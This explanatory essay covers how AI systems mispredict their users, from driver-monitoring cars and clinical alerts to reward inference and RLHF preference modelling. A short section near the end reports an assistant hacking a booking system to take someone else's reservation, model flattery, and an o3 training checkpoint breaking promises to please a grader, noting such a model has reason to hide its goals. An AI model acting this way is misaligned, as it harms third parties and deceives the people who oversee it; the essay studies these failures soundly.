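# When mistaken predictions of human behavior by AI fail safely and when they fail badly

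## What it means for a system to predict its user, and to be wrong

AI systems that work alongside people act on predictions about what their users want, what they already know, whether they are paying attention and what they will do next. These predictions often rest on little evidence, and some are wrong. A wrong prediction may annoy someone for a second or it may kill them. The system's error rate explains only part of this difference, and much of the rest depends on what happens after the error.

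Three invented cases show different ways a system can be wrong about its user. A car is steering itself along a highway at 110 km/h. Its software registers the driver as attentive because a sensor in the steering column detects the weight of a hand on the wheel, but the driver is reading a message. In a hospital, a program calculates that a patient's kidneys are failing and puts an alert on the doctor's screen, beside the order for a drug that the kidneys can no longer clear. It is her sixtieth alert of the shift, and she closes it as she did the other fifty-nine. In the third case, a man asks an AI assistant to "clean up" a folder of photographs, meaning that he wants them sorted by year, and the assistant deletes everything that looks like a duplicate.

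### Computed predictions and built-in assumptions

The part of the system that fails in these scenes is usually called the user model. In 1988 Kass and Finin, in *Modeling the User in Natural Language Systems*, first defined it broadly as the knowledge about a user, "either explicitly or implicitly encoded", that a system uses to improve the interaction. They found this definition too weak because it gives every interactive program a user model. Even a FORTRAN compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, has one, made up of its designers' assumptions about programmers. Kass and Finin set implicit models aside as not very interesting. For studying failures, implicit models are at least as interesting as explicit ones, so the broad definition is more useful here. A user model is whatever a system computes or assumes about what its user wants, knows, attends to or will do.

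*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear example of the computed kind. The software watches a person's screen and writes statements about that person in plain English, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. From a wedding invitation, it may infer that the user is invited to a friend's wedding (1.0) and needs to buy or rent a suit (0.4). It also rates how quickly each statement will go out of date. When new screenshots arrive, it looks up related statements and revises them. Eighteen people checked what the system had inferred from their email. The statements with the highest confidence were all accurate, and the average accuracy across all statements was 76%. Many statements were therefore wrong, but users can review the list, with its confidence scores, and edit or delete any of them.

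A prediction built into a design as an assumption is not recorded as a separate entry that can be struck out. In *The De-scription of Technical Objects*, Akrich (1992) described designers as defining their future users in advance, with "specific tastes, competences, motives", and then inscribing that prediction in the object. Sometimes designers state the prediction openly. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard that defines the "levels" of driving automation, assigns roles to the driver and to the system. These are the roles the design expects, whatever the person actually does. A driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver, and is neglecting it. This makes sense as a way to assign responsibility, but it is a strange prediction because no amount of inattentive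 driving counts against it.

Software can revise a computed prediction while it runs, but a built-in assumption usually stands until somebody redesigns the product. Most real systems use both. The car in the first scene computed its driver's attention from the weight on the wheel, but its designers supplied the assumption that a driver with a hand on the wheel is watching the road. If the software cannot represent a driver who holds the wheel while looking away from the road, its user model is misspecified, meaning that its assumptions leave out the way the person actually behaves.

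### Cars, clinics and assistants

Partial driving automation, SAE's Level 2, means that a system steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. It typically works in free-flowing traffic, on interstate-type roads, in fair weather. The plain-language chart in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022) states, "You are driving whenever these driver support features are engaged", even with feet off the pedals and no hand steering. Carmakers more often advertise the technology as a convenience that reduces stress and relieves monotony, as SAE Update noted, and the newest versions allow hands-free driving. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, describes the driver as "on the loop" instead of in it, having moved from acting to supervising. This design relies on a prediction that someone with very little to do will keep watching.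 Many cars therefore add a driver monitoring system, sensors and software that judge whether the driver is paying attention, so that a computed prediction checks the one built into the design. Such monitoring now has its own technical specification, ISO's *Road vehicles — Driver readiness and intervention management* (2025).

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians alerts, risk scores or advice about a patient. It includes drug-interaction warnings, reminders and diagnostic suggestions, and much of it predicts the patient. One example in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US regulator FDA, estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. *Realism about user modelling* (Sparck Jones, 1989) distinguishes the "patient", whom the system's decisions are about, from the "agent",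 who operates the system. A risk score can be right about the patient while the software's designers are wrong about the agent, and mainly the second error concerns the relation between a system and its user. The designers assume that a clinician will see the output, have time for it and weigh it against other knowledge. US law turns part of this assumption into a test. Software can avoid regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, it is meant to let clinicians review the basis of a recommendation for themselves, so that they need not rely primarily on it. FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails this test, since a clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. This is also a user model, but it leaves open how many clinicians with enough time do check, and how many fall into overreliance, following advice that their own check would have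 shown to be wrong.

Language model assistants are programs that answer requests in ordinary language. Their models are trained on a great deal of text to produce likely continuations, and then trained further to be helpful. An assistant has to infer what a person wants from the request and any files or memories of earlier conversations it can reach, but people leave most of what they mean unsaid. Two colleagues can understand each other this way because they share a background. Shaikh and colleagues point out that AI systems share little or no background with their users and fill the gap with assumptions, which leads to one-size-fits-all answers and poor handling of ambiguous requests. Developers have tried two main remedies, clarifying questions and a memory of past chats. Assistants now also edit files, run programs and carry out suggestions that the user never requested, so they can act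 on a misreading before the user has read anything. In Sparck Jones's terms, the user is often both agent and patient, which at least means that the person who suffers from the error is the one using the assistant.

Kass and Finin concluded that user models were viable only where the penalty for error was low. Where it was high, they thought a system should make only well-justified assumptions about its user, and the user should remain responsible. The use of these systems in cars and hospitals in a sense follows that advice, since the driver is still responsible for driving and the doctor still makes the decisions. But leaving responsibility with a person assumes that the person will exercise it, and in the first two scenes that assumption was wrong.

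### Recoverable and compounding failures

A recoverable failure is an error about the user that does little harm before someone or something notices and undoes it. A compounding failure is an error about the user that makes later errors more likely or more harmful. Repair is when the system or a person notices and corrects a wrong model of the user. Some failures are neither recoverable nor compounding, such as when a car's first error about a driver sends it off the road, leaving no later errors to make worse. Classifying a failure requires asking how much harm occurs before anyone notices the error, who could notice it, and whether anyone can restore the earlier state.

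How much harm a mistaken prediction does before anyone notices depends on the circumstances as much as on the mistake. At 110 km/h, a car covers about 30 meters every second that its driver spends on a message. Photographs deleted by mistake can be recovered as long as they sit in a recycle bin. Google PAIR's design guide *Errors + Graceful Failure* also considers the user's state. Users who are inexperienced, multitasking or short of time have less attention to spare for checking what a system has done, so the same error carries more risk.

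Google PAIR's guide separates two kinds of error by who can notice them. In a context error, the system works as intended but rests on a wrong assumption about what the user wants at that time or place. For example, a recipe app might suggest dinners every evening to someone who works night shifts and would prefer breakfast. The user sees this mistake at once. In a background error, neither the user nor the system detects the problem. The hospital alert comes close to this, because the doctor does not know what she closed and the software has recorded a closed alert. User feedback will rarely expose such errors, so the guide recommends testing for them separately.

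A person who notices an error also needs the power to correct it. Hoffmann recounts how Arkansas used an algorithm to set hours of home care for people with disabilities. It miscalculated the hours for more than 19% of them. They complained, but neither the agency nor the vendor found the fault until a lawsuit forced an inspection of the software. The algorithm was wrong about the people it assessed rather than its operators, but a user who cannot correct a system faces the same obstacle. Kass and Finin had seen a version of this problem in dialogue programs. Either side can correct a mistake when both may interrupt, but the user has no way to stop an exchange that the system alone controls.

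It is often easy to restore files to their earlier state, but it may be impossible to undo the effects of a drug a patient has already received. Handing control back to the person is frequently the simplest remedy, but it can also do harm. Google PAIR gives the example of a navigation system that stops giving directions to someone in an unfamiliar place at rush hour. A person who takes over needs to know what the situation is, what to do next and how to do it.

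Deleting the photographs can be a recoverable mistake or one that leads to others. If the man notices the gap that afternoon and restores the photographs from the bin, the failure was recoverable. But if the assistant has meanwhile stored a note that he likes duplicates removed, the misreading will affect later tasks too, and the assistant will treat each one as a request it already understands. Similarly, if the hospital's managers count closed alerts as read, they will take the doctor's click as evidence that alerts work and have no reason to send her fewer.

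Researchers who study conversation have long argued that repair matters as much as accuracy. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, a 1985 report from Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, Suchman argued that people understand each other because talk lets them "detect, remedy, and at times even exploit" their uncertainty about what an action means, not because they reliably recognize intent. A lecturer who sees brows wrinkle, for example, goes over the point again. Suchman also studied videotapes of people using a photocopier with an expert help system for the first time. The system guessed the user's plan from whatever actions the machine could detect, then interpreted the user's further actions in light of that guess, so a wrong guess could distort its interpretation of everything that followed. Worse, if a user's mistaken step happened to fit what the system predicted next, the machine would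 carry on, and the trouble would surface later, when nobody could see where it had begun.

### What repair is worth

Frequent repair can keep a system's misreadings of its user rare. Suppose that a system starts out reading its user correctly, that it has a 0.05 chance of slipping into a misreading at each step while it is right, and that whenever it is wrong, there is a 0.8 chance per step that someone or something corrects it. Let w be the probability that it is wrong at a given step. One step later that probability is 0.2w + 0.05(1 − w), where the first term is the chance that an old misreading persists and the second is the chance that a new one begins. In the long run, corrections balance new misreadings, so 0.8w = 0.05(1 − w), which gives w = 0.05/0.85, or about 6%.

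Without repair, the system stays right for ten steps only if it avoids a slip at every step, which has probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. The chance of being wrong after ten steps is therefore about 40%, and it tends to 1 as the steps go on, even though the rate of fresh errors is the same 5% as before.

| Chance of misreading per step | Chance of repair per step | Wrong after 10 steps | Wrong in the long run |
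|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 6% | 6% |
| 0.025 | 0.8 | 3% | 3% |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 27% | 33% |
| 0.05 | 0 | 40% | 100% |
| 0.025 | 0 | 22% | 100% |

Halving the error rate helps in every row, but without repair it only delays the first misreading, from 20 steps to 40 on average, and that misreading is never corrected. Even weak repair, at 0.1 per step, keeps the system right two-thirds of the time.

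The calculation measures time spent wrong, not harm. Being wrong 6% of the time is fine for an app that suggests recipes but terrible for a car if a single bad step can kill. The calculation also assumes that the chances of error and repair stay fixed, but in a compounding failure they change. Suppose a misreading gets harder to spot the longer it lasts, so that the chance of repair starts at 0.8 and halves at every step. Most misreadings still end quickly, but about 8% never end. Within a few hundred steps, such a system is more likely than not to be stuck in a permanent misreading, even though its chance of a fresh error never rose above 5%.

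## How errors about people distort what a system infers they want

More evidence about a person does not always correct a system's misreading of them, because the system must interpret that evidence using some assumption about how people behave. Suppose someone buys the same peanuts every week, and an AI shopping assistant concludes that they like those peanuts. The assistant can revise this conclusion after every purchase, but it cannot revise the built-in assumption behind it that people mostly buy whichever item on the shelf they like best.

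In what researchers call reward inference, a system works backward from what a person did to the rewards that would explain it. A reward here is a number for how much the person values an outcome.

### From choices to values

Most reward inference assumes noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality: people choose better options more often than worse ones, and a number sets how reliably they do so. The probability that a person chooses option c from a set of options C is

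P(c | θ, C) = exp(β · r(c, θ)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′, θ))

Here θ is a hypothesis about what the person values, and r(c, θ) is the reward of option c if that hypothesis is true. The sum runs over every option c′ in C so that the probabilities add up to 1. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the person comes closer to always picking the best option.

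The system then applies Bayes' rule, P(θ | c, C) ∝ P(c | θ, C) · P(θ). It multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the observed choice under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Probability shifts toward the hypotheses under which the choice was more likely.

Real people can depart from the formula in several ways. They may not have considered every option in C, or they may have had options that C leaves out. Their reliability may change between decisions. They may also err systematically, for instance by always undervaluing the future, whereas the formula allows only for random errors. Any of these departures makes the user model misspecified unless one of the system's hypotheses allows for it. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) defines a set of models as misspecified if even the best-fitting one stays some positive distance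 from the truth.

### The shopper who saw one pack

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a robot that watches someone buy peanuts. The store has an expensive pack with flashy packaging and a cheaper, duller pack with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. The robot assumes that the shopper saw both, and infers that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

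An example with invented numbers shows how the error grows. Suppose the robot starts with two equally likely hypotheses: the shopper values flashy packs 2 more than plain ones, or values plain packs 2 more than flashy ones. Let β be 1. If both packs were in view, the probability of a flashy purchase would be e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, under the first hypothesis and 0.12 under the second. One flashy purchase moves the probability of the first hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.88. Each further one multiplies the odds by e², about 7.4, so after three purchases in total the probability is 0.998.

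With only one pack to choose from, both hypotheses give the purchase a probability of 1, so a robot that knew what the shopper had seen would learn nothing and stay at 0.50 however many purchases it observed. The misspecified robot grows more confident with more data, without becoming more accurate. Assuming a less reliable shopper only slows this down. With β at 0.1, the robot reaches 0.998 after thirty purchases instead of three.

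The last column of the table below shows a third robot, which initially puts the chance that the shopper never notices the plain pack at 50%.

| Flashy packs bought | Robot assumes both seen | Robot knows only one seen | Robot allows for either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 10 | above 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 30 | above 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

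The third robot is misled at first and then recovers. A noisily rational shopper who liked flashy packs and saw both kinds would still pick up a plain one about one time in eight. As the unbroken run of flashy purchases grows, the robot finds a better explanation, which is that the shopper does not see the plain pack at all. The first robot has the same data, but none of its hypotheses predicts an unbroken run, so it settles on the one that fits least badly. A poor fit between the data and every hypothesis can serve as a warning, and some robots use it to lower their confidence in their model of a person in real time.

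### Wrong assumptions about someone's options

Freedman and colleagues sorted a robot's mistakes about a person's options into five classes. In each label, the letter shows whether the person really had the best option (A) or only the robot's list contained it (B), and the number shows how the two lists differ. They simulated each class in four grid-shaped worlds with patches of lava. They then measured regret, which is the true reward the robot lost by learning from the wrong list instead of the right one, and is negative when the mistake helped.

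| Class | Robot's list of the person's options | Did the person have the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves some out | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds some | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Leaves some out and adds others | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Adds some | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Leaves some out and adds others | No | 2.059 |

Median regret was zero in every class, so most of these mistakes did not change what the robot went on to do. Swapping the robot's list with the person's turns A1 into A2 and vice versa. The swap also reverses the sign of the regret, as long as the person would pick the same thing from both lists. Freedman and colleagues proved that the expected regret is therefore zero when each pair of lists is equally likely to occur either way round. Real mistakes are probably not so balanced. A designer who knows everything on the shelves, for example, is more likely to overestimate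 what a shopper noticed than to underestimate it.

B3 was by far the worst class, with regret as high as 24.7 in one trial. In one B3 example, the person chooses between two bad routes and takes the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list of options leaves out the worse route and adds shorter ones with less lava. The person's choice is now the worst on the list, so the robot infers that the person prefers long routes and lava, the opposite of the truth. The peanut case belongs to B2, assuming that the shopper would have preferred the plain pack. B2 errors usually don't cause this reversal because the robot's list includes any worse options the person turned down. But the shopper saw only one pack and turned nothing down, so the inference could be reversed there too.

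A choice that is missing from the robot's list is much less dangerous. When the robot observes something it had treated as impossible, it can detect that its model is wrong and fall back on a safe default. Freedman and colleagues also suggest erring toward a long list of assumed options, since this makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. But a longer list also means that fewer choices will look impossible, and the robot in the peanut case went wrong because its list was too long.

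### How much a small error can matter

Nobody will ever have a perfect model of human behavior, so it matters whether a nearly right model leads to a nearly right inference about what people want. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging result about this and one encouraging one. They measured the error in the human model by its KL divergence from real behavior, which is zero when the model gives every action its true probability and grows as the model gives lower probability to the actions the person actually takes.

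Theorem 2, the discouraging result, covers tasks with continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any such task, any assumed model, any set of observed actions and any margin of error, however small, there is a possible person whose true reward is far from the inferred one, with a squared error more than half of the largest possible value. This person's behavior stays within the margin of the model in every situation, and their most likely actions are exactly the observed ones. The proof constructs this person by changing the model's behavior only in tiny intervals around the observed actions. These intervals contain all of the data but are too narrow to move the person's behavior far from the model's. A real driver like this would have a special preference for a steering angle of 12.41 degrees but not for 12.40, and Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely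 in practice.

Theorem 3 is the encouraging result:

E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)]

The expected squared distance between the inferred reward parameters θ̃ and the true ones θ* has an upper bound proportional to the divergence between the person's real behavior π* and the assumed behavior π̃, averaged over the situations the person actually gets into. Halving the error in the human model therefore halves this bound.

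The constant c comes from requiring both kinds of behavior to be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. This means that if we plot the logarithm of an action's probability in a given situation against θ, the curve must bend downward everywhere at a rate of at least c. The curve can therefore have only one peak, so once an action starts to become less likely as θ rises, it cannot become more likely again. Most ordinary preferences seem to work this way. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because the chocolate has improved.

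The condition fails when an action is best for two separate ranges of θ. Hong and colleagues give an example on a three-by-three grid, where going up is optimal for θ between 0 and 4 and between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. The condition also fails if the curve is flat. The shopper who sees one pack buys it regardless of taste, so the purchase has the same probability for every θ and Theorem 3 does not apply.

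Hong and colleagues simulated people on three small grids, each with a distant goal, a closer but smaller prize, and lava. Some underestimated how often they would slip in the wrong direction, and others cared too little about the future. In both cases, the error in the inferred value of the goal grew less than proportionally with the divergence. The same held in Lunar Lander, a game in which the system had to infer the location of a landing pad from how simulated pilots flew toward it. The pilots either misjudged their engines or were still learning to fly.

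The researchers then recorded ten people, including members of their own lab, playing Lunar Lander. These players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had flown far enough sideways. As the assumed model moved from near-perfect play toward an imitation of the players, the inferred location of the pad became steadily more accurate. This is reassuring, but the model was bound to approach the truth smoothly because the researchers improved it by mixing in more and more of the players' own behavior. A designer who is wrong about what people notice could not rely on such smooth improvement.

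The experiments are also better evidence than the bound itself, which can be very loose. For someone who discounts the future too steeply, Hong and colleagues show that the divergence is at most

2 · |A| · R · |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where |A| is the number of actions, R the largest reward, and γ̃ and γ* the assumed and real discount factors, which set how much each later step counts. The grids had five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98. For a person whose real factor is 0.90, the formula gives a limit of 1,200, which is no use for pinning down a reward known to lie between 1 and 4.

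Skalse and Abate (2024) were much more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They objected that the log-concavity condition is opaque and that the distance between two sets of reward numbers is a poor measure of error. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot but doesn't change any decision, while two sets of tiny rewards can be almost identical and lead to opposite decisions. They therefore compared rewards by how they rank courses of action. By that measure, an arbitrarily small mistake about a person's discount factor, or about how the world responds to actions, can leave the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one.

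This can happen because some changes to a reward cancel out over time. For example, if someone receives an advance at one step and repays it at the next, with the repayment adjusted exactly for their discounting, their behavior stays the same however large the advance. But if the system has the discount factor slightly wrong, the repayment no longer cancels the advance, and a big enough advance will outweigh everything else in the reward. If the system instead has the wrong value for β, it still ranks courses of action correctly, as long as the true β is constant.

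Both sets of results can be true because they cover different tasks. In the experiments by Hong and colleagues, the system started with the form of the person's goal and had to infer one number. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, including ones with enormous advances and repayments. They point out that restricting the candidates might avoid the problem, but only if the true reward is among them. Inferring a missing detail of a known goal therefore seems much safer than inferring from scratch what someone cares about.

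### Assuming the wrong kind of irrationality

A small error in the human model may be tolerable, but assuming that people are noisily rational is often a large error. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with a range of biases, including shortsightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control over chance events. When the system treated these people as noisily rational, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored their behavior and kept its prior. In one case, a shortsighted person walks to a small nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. The system assumes that the person weighed both rewards and concludes that they value the small one nearly as much as the large one.

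Chan and colleagues found that a system often inferred what people wanted better when it assumed the right type of bias at the wrong strength than when it assumed noisy rationality. The same was often true when the system assumed one mathematical version of shortsightedness and the person had another.

A correctly modeled bias could even make people's preferences easier to infer. In a simulated highway merge with four possible sets of preferences, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever they wanted, so watching them yielded only 0.004 of a possible 1.39 units of information about their preferences. Short-sighted drivers, who planned only three steps ahead, would swerve off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and watching them yielded 0.70 units. A system can use a bias this way only if its designers know which bias people have.

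Inferring what people want while they are still learning a task is harder than the Lunar Lander results suggest. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) finds that it is not enough for the learner to do well in the long run, because they can do so without revealing how they rank the worse options. The paper does give guarantees for noisily rational learners, with an accuracy that depends on how often they visit each situation.

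### Preference learning in language models

Developers of language models also rely on noisy rationality. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt, a "reward model" learns scores that predict their choices, and developers train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Developers usually fit the scores using the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that people prefer answer 1 to answer 0 with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₀)), where r₁ and r₀ are the answers' scores. This is the noisy rationality formula with two options and β set to 1.

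If people split evenly between two answers, the Bradley–Terry model scores the answers as equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, points out that people may also split evenly when one answer is much worse but readers with limited time miss the flaw, such as a subtle error in fluent prose. The model then wrongly treats the answers as close in quality.

If people paid equal attention to every comparison, all the scores would shrink by the same factor and keep their order, but uneven attention can change the order. In an example from Xing, A is the best answer, B is second and C is worst. People prefer A to B 60% of the time and A to C 60% of the time, but they prefer B to C 88% of the time because they look at that pair more carefully. The majority is right about every pair, but the fitted scores put B first because its large win over C counts for more than its narrow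 loss to A.

*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) summarizes a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues of a similar distortion. When people's choices depend on context that the learner does not observe, and the learner sees all pairs equally often, the scores rank answers by how often they win on average rather than by their average value to people. In Xing's example, B wins 64% of its comparisons and A wins 60%, so B ranks higher.

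Collecting more comparisons does not solve this. Xing proves that choices alone cannot separate an answer's quality from the attention it got or from a habitual preference, such as one for a familiar format. Even when the level of attention is known, halving it roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed to tell which of two answers is better.

Votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models, show some sign of the problem. Xing analyzed 15,001 votes on 32 models and looked for cycles, in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and the result for A and C is inconsistent with the other two. Scores on a single scale cannot represent these patterns, which made up 4.2% of the variation in the votes, compared with an average of 2.5% from chance alone. The excess is statistically clear but small, and uneven attention may not be the cause, since pooling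 different voters and prompts can also create cycles.

Differences between people can also distort what a system infers they want. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that comparisons of two answers cannot reveal which types of people supplied them, and that identifying those types requires rankings of three or more answers. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) adds that each anonymous user may supply only one comparison, which makes it impossible to sort users into groups and learn a reward for each group. The system then has to use a single reward model for everyone.

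Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tested what happens when the errors all point the same way. They built training data from questions that tempt people into well-known mistakes, such as judging a detailed story more probable than a single fact it contains, and marked the mistaken answer as preferred in three out of four comparisons. Training on this data reduced a small language model's rate of correct answers from 42.4% to 1.8%. Changing β to another fixed value did not help, much as Skalse and Abate's result about β would suggest.

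Horter and colleagues then had a second language model estimate how likely it was that bias had influenced each choice, and lowered β for the suspect ones. This raised the score to 67.6%. The gain exceeded 80 percentage points for biases that the second model detected with more than 85% accuracy, and was at most 1 point for those it detected with less than 55%. The test was severe, since the choices were simulated and the majority was wrong by design, but the results suggest that correcting for a bias depends on being able to recognize it.

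### When the model knows better

Reward inference grew partly out of the worry that machines would not understand what people want. Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the studies with Freedman, Chan and Hong and now works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, once worried that a robot told to clean a room would not infer that it should leave a house of cards standing. In a 2024 talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan argued that this is largely no longer the problem. A modern language model can infer that the owner probably cares about the house of cards, "but that's not the optimization target we give it."

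Developers still train models on human feedback, which can reward behavior that the model could predict people would not want. In one of Dragan's examples, a user asks for a table at a fully booked restaurant. The assistant hacks the booking system and puts the user's name on someone else's reservation. The user sees only that they have a table and gives a thumbs-up. Xu and colleagues attribute flattery by language models to a similar confusion, between a user's approval and an accurate answer.

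One possible remedy is to ask the model what people want and train it on the answer. Dragan considered this promising but not yet reliable, because models in 2024 could reverse a moral judgment when asked for only a yes or no instead of an explanation. Another possible remedy is to keep several hypotheses about the reward instead of settling on one. This helps when the feedback leaves a question open, such as whether people who like a few emojis would like a lot of them, but not when the feedback is systematically biased. In the peanut case, for example, the robot kept both hypotheses throughout and still reached 0.998.

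Later experiments support Dragan's distinction between what a model knows and what its training rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. They trained copies of each on invented documents about what OpenAI's leadership wanted and what the "grader", the automated process that scores the model's work, would reward. They then gave the copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

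The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said that leadership wanted honesty but the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when the documents reversed the two preferences. The early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively, so the grader's supposed preferences had gained influence during training. The documents stated what the developers wanted, so ignorance of it cannot explain this result. Models that have had safety training may behave differently.

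The distinction also affects how easily people can correct the error. Dragan argued that a model that had misunderstood people would not try to hide what it was doing, and people would have plenty of opportunities to correct it. A model that pursues a goal despite predicting that people would object has a reason to hide it from them.

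## Whether a system can tell that it has misread the person

People can correct a system's mistake about them only if they notice it, and sometimes the mistake is predicting that they are paying attention when they are not. It would help if the system could find such errors itself by comparing what the person does with what its user model predicts.

Some robots can tell that they have misread a person, but in early 2024 two Ford cars could not, although each had a camera pointed at the driver's face, and three people died.

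### Treating surprise as evidence

Noisy rationality includes a number, β, for how reliably a person picks the better option. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) instead treats β as the robot's confidence in its own model of the person. Someone whose actions look random under the model may have a good reason that the model leaves out, such as a puddle in their way. The robot estimates β again after every action it observes.

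The robot keeps a belief b(β), which gives a probability to each of about ten possible values of β. When the person takes action u in situation x, the robot applies Bayes' rule:

b_new(β) = P(u | x; β, θ) · b(β) / Σ P(u | x; β′, θ) · b(β′)

Here θ is what the model assumes the person wants, such as a place they are walking to, and the sum is over every β′ the robot considers. P(u | x; β, θ) is the noisy rationality formula, with each action scored by the total distance the person would walk if they started with that action. Between observations, the robot moves its belief slightly back toward equal probabilities, so that old evidence gradually counts for less.

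Suppose a person has two possible actions whose rewards differ by 2, and β is either 1 or 0.1. The robot initially assigns a probability of 0.90 to β = 1. If β is 1, the person takes the worse action with probability 1/(1 + e²), or 0.12. If β is 0.1, that probability is 1/(1 + e^0.2), or 0.45. Each time the person takes the worse action, the odds in favor of β = 1 fall to about a quarter of what they were.

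| Surprising actions so far | Probability that β is 1 | Predicted chance that the next action is also surprising | The same prediction if the robot considers only β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 15% | 12% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 22% | 12% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 32% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.14 | 40% | 12% |

A robot that considers only β = 1 cannot change its estimate of β. Even after three surprises in a row, to which its model assigns a probability of less than 0.002, it makes the same prediction as it did at the start.

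The robot with two hypotheses also regains confidence more slowly than it loses it. An unsurprising action multiplies the odds in favor of β = 1 by only 1.6, so after three surprises the robot needs nine unsurprising actions to get back to 0.90. This imbalance is useful if overconfidence could injure someone.

Fisac and colleagues tested the method on a small four-rotor drone that had to cross a room while a person walked through it. The drone's model assumed that the person was walking straight to a known destination. The drone used its belief about β to calculate how likely the person was to be at each point on the floor at each later moment, and it rejected flight paths with more than a 1% estimated chance of collision. The predicted positions formed a narrow track toward the destination when the drone's confidence in the model was high, but they spread across the floor when it fell, so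 the drone had to keep farther from the person.

The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. They compared the adaptive method with two drones whose β was fixed, one at 10 (confident predictions) and the other at 0.05 (uncertain predictions). When people walked straight to a known destination, all three did about equally well. When people stepped around a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's map, the adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance and reached its goal sooner than the other two, which came closer to people. When people headed for a destination that the model did not include, all three drones kept similar distances, but the adaptive one finished several seconds faster.

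The adaptive drone did not detect the coffee spill. It only had to detect that its model was predicting badly, which is much easier than working out why. However, the test used recordings of people, who could not react to the drone. People who are near a robot may change course when it hesitates or swerves.

### Getting the warning in time

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) extended the idea from predicting where a person will walk to inferring what a person wants a robot to do, using evidence such as a push on the robot's arm. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (2021) calculated how long a robot takes to detect that its model cannot explain a person's behavior, for 1,010 starting positions of the person in a room. Designers can use these delays to look for the positions where a robot would stay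 overconfident longest.

In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) combined the method with Trajectron++, a neural network that predicts how other road users will move. The network gives a most likely steering rate and acceleration for another car, with a spread around each. Nakamura and Bansal divided the variance of each spread by β, which could fall from 1 to 0.03. At 0.03, the range of movements that the self-driving car had to allow for was almost six times as wide as at 1.

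They simulated two situations that were rare in the network's training data. In one, a car waiting in the rightmost lane makes a U-turn across the path of a self-driving car traveling at about 76 km/h. Without the confidence estimate, the self-driving car detected a possible collision only 10 meters before the stop line, braked as hard as it could and still crashed. With the estimate, it detected the danger 52 meters before the line, two seconds earlier, and stopped with moderate braking.

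In the other situation, a driver ran a stop sign while the cars nearby stayed still. The network had used those cars as evidence that this driver would stay still too. Its confidence dropped sharply as soon as the driver moved, and the self-driving car detected the danger at 48 meters instead of 6.

Nakamura and Bansal chose the minimum of 0.03 by hand to keep the car safe in these two scenarios without making it overly cautious. Their results show that the method can work there, but they don't show how often it would make a car brake needlessly in ordinary traffic.

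All these methods depend on the person doing something to which the model assigns a low probability, and some errors never lead to that. For example, the shopper in the previous section buys flashy packs of peanuts because they have not noticed the plain ones. A robot that updated β while watching this shopper would grow more confident in its model, because someone with a very reliable taste for flashy packs would buy exactly the same things. The unbroken run of purchases was suspicious when β was fixed at 1, but a robot that can raise β can attribute the run to that reliable taste.

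### A fifth of a second of attention

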